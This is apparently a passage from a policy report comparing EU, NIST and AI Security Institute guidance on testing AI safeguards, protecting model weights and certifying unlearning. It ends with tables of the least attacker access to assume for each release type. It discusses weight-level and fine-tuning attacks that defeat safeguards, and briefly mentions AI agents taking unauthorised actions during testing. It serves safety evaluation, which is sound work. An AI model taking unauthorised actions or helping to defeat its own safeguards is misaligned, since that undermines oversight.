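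The code also asks companies to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This should reveal when safety depends on restricted access. Signatories also agree to protect the weights, unless the model is less capable than one anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense as a judgement about marginal risk, because a thief would gain little.

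NIST's draft guidance is voluntary and covers models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously endanger public safety or could easily be modified to do so. NIST advises developers to fine-tune a model when measuring its abilities. For tests of safeguards, it suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, from a hosted service to the weights themselves, and finding the lowest level at which testers can defeat the safeguards. That result would be more informative than a single pass or fail. NIST also advises against developing a model whose safety relies on confidentiality unless the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. A developer that relies on hosting to keep a capability out of reach should therefore be able to show that its security is adequate.

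The AI Security Institute focuses on the deployed system. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they expect, gather evidence with outside help, and repeat the assessment regularly. Its guidance doesn't require weight-level tests or cover security against model theft. However, Institute researchers worked with Che and colleagues on the attacks that change weights, which suggests that the Institute considers them useful evidence.

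| Guidance | Status | Does it require weight-level testing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with binding law | In effect for open-weight models that rely on safeguards in the weights; "as appropriate" for hosted ones |
| NIST on misuse risk | Voluntary, second public draft | No, but it recommends fine-tuning and considering access to the weights |
| AI Security Institute on safeguards | Recommended practice | No |

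None of the three includes a scheme for certifying that a model has lost a capability. NIST lists unlearning as one possible safeguard and calls for evidence before anyone relies on it. The EU code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data but not unlearning.

More recent US documents address related problems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers on AI agents that take significant unauthorised actions during training or testing. A draft NIST classification of attacks on AI systems, released in November (NIST, 2026), sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Certificates from different developers would be easier to compare if they described attackers in shared terms like these.

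Companies' own policies mostly make the same division. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and treats the security of the weights and the safeguards on a deployed model as separate components. A certificate for a hosted model could likewise have one part on what users can reach and another on how well the developer protects the weights.

### The least access to assume

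If a developer claims that a capability is absent, the evaluator should test with full read and write access even if the model is hosted, because the claim is about the weights. If the developer claims only that users can't reach the capability, the minimum access the evaluator should assume attackers have depends on the type of release. In either case, the evaluator should assume that attackers know the unlearning method and adapt to the model's replies.

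| Type of release | Least access to assume | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, prompts only | Repeated prompts, plus output probabilities if the service shows them | This is what users have, and filters and bans can count if the evaluator tests them |
| Hosted, with fewer safeguards for vetted users | Prompts to the version with the fewest safeguards | A vetted user may misuse the model or lose control of an account |
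| Hosted, with a fine-tuning service | Write access through the service, including training on harmless data | Customers can change the weights without seeing them |
| Hosted, where the certificate also covers theft | Full read and write access, with a budget to match the thief's | Filters and bans don't travel with a stolen copy |
| Hosted now, with publication planned | Full read and write access before publication | The developer can't recall the weights afterwards |
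| Weights supplied to selected customers | Full read and write access, unless secure hardware prevents it | Customers run the model on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Open-weight | Full read and write access | Anyone can change a copy and share the result |
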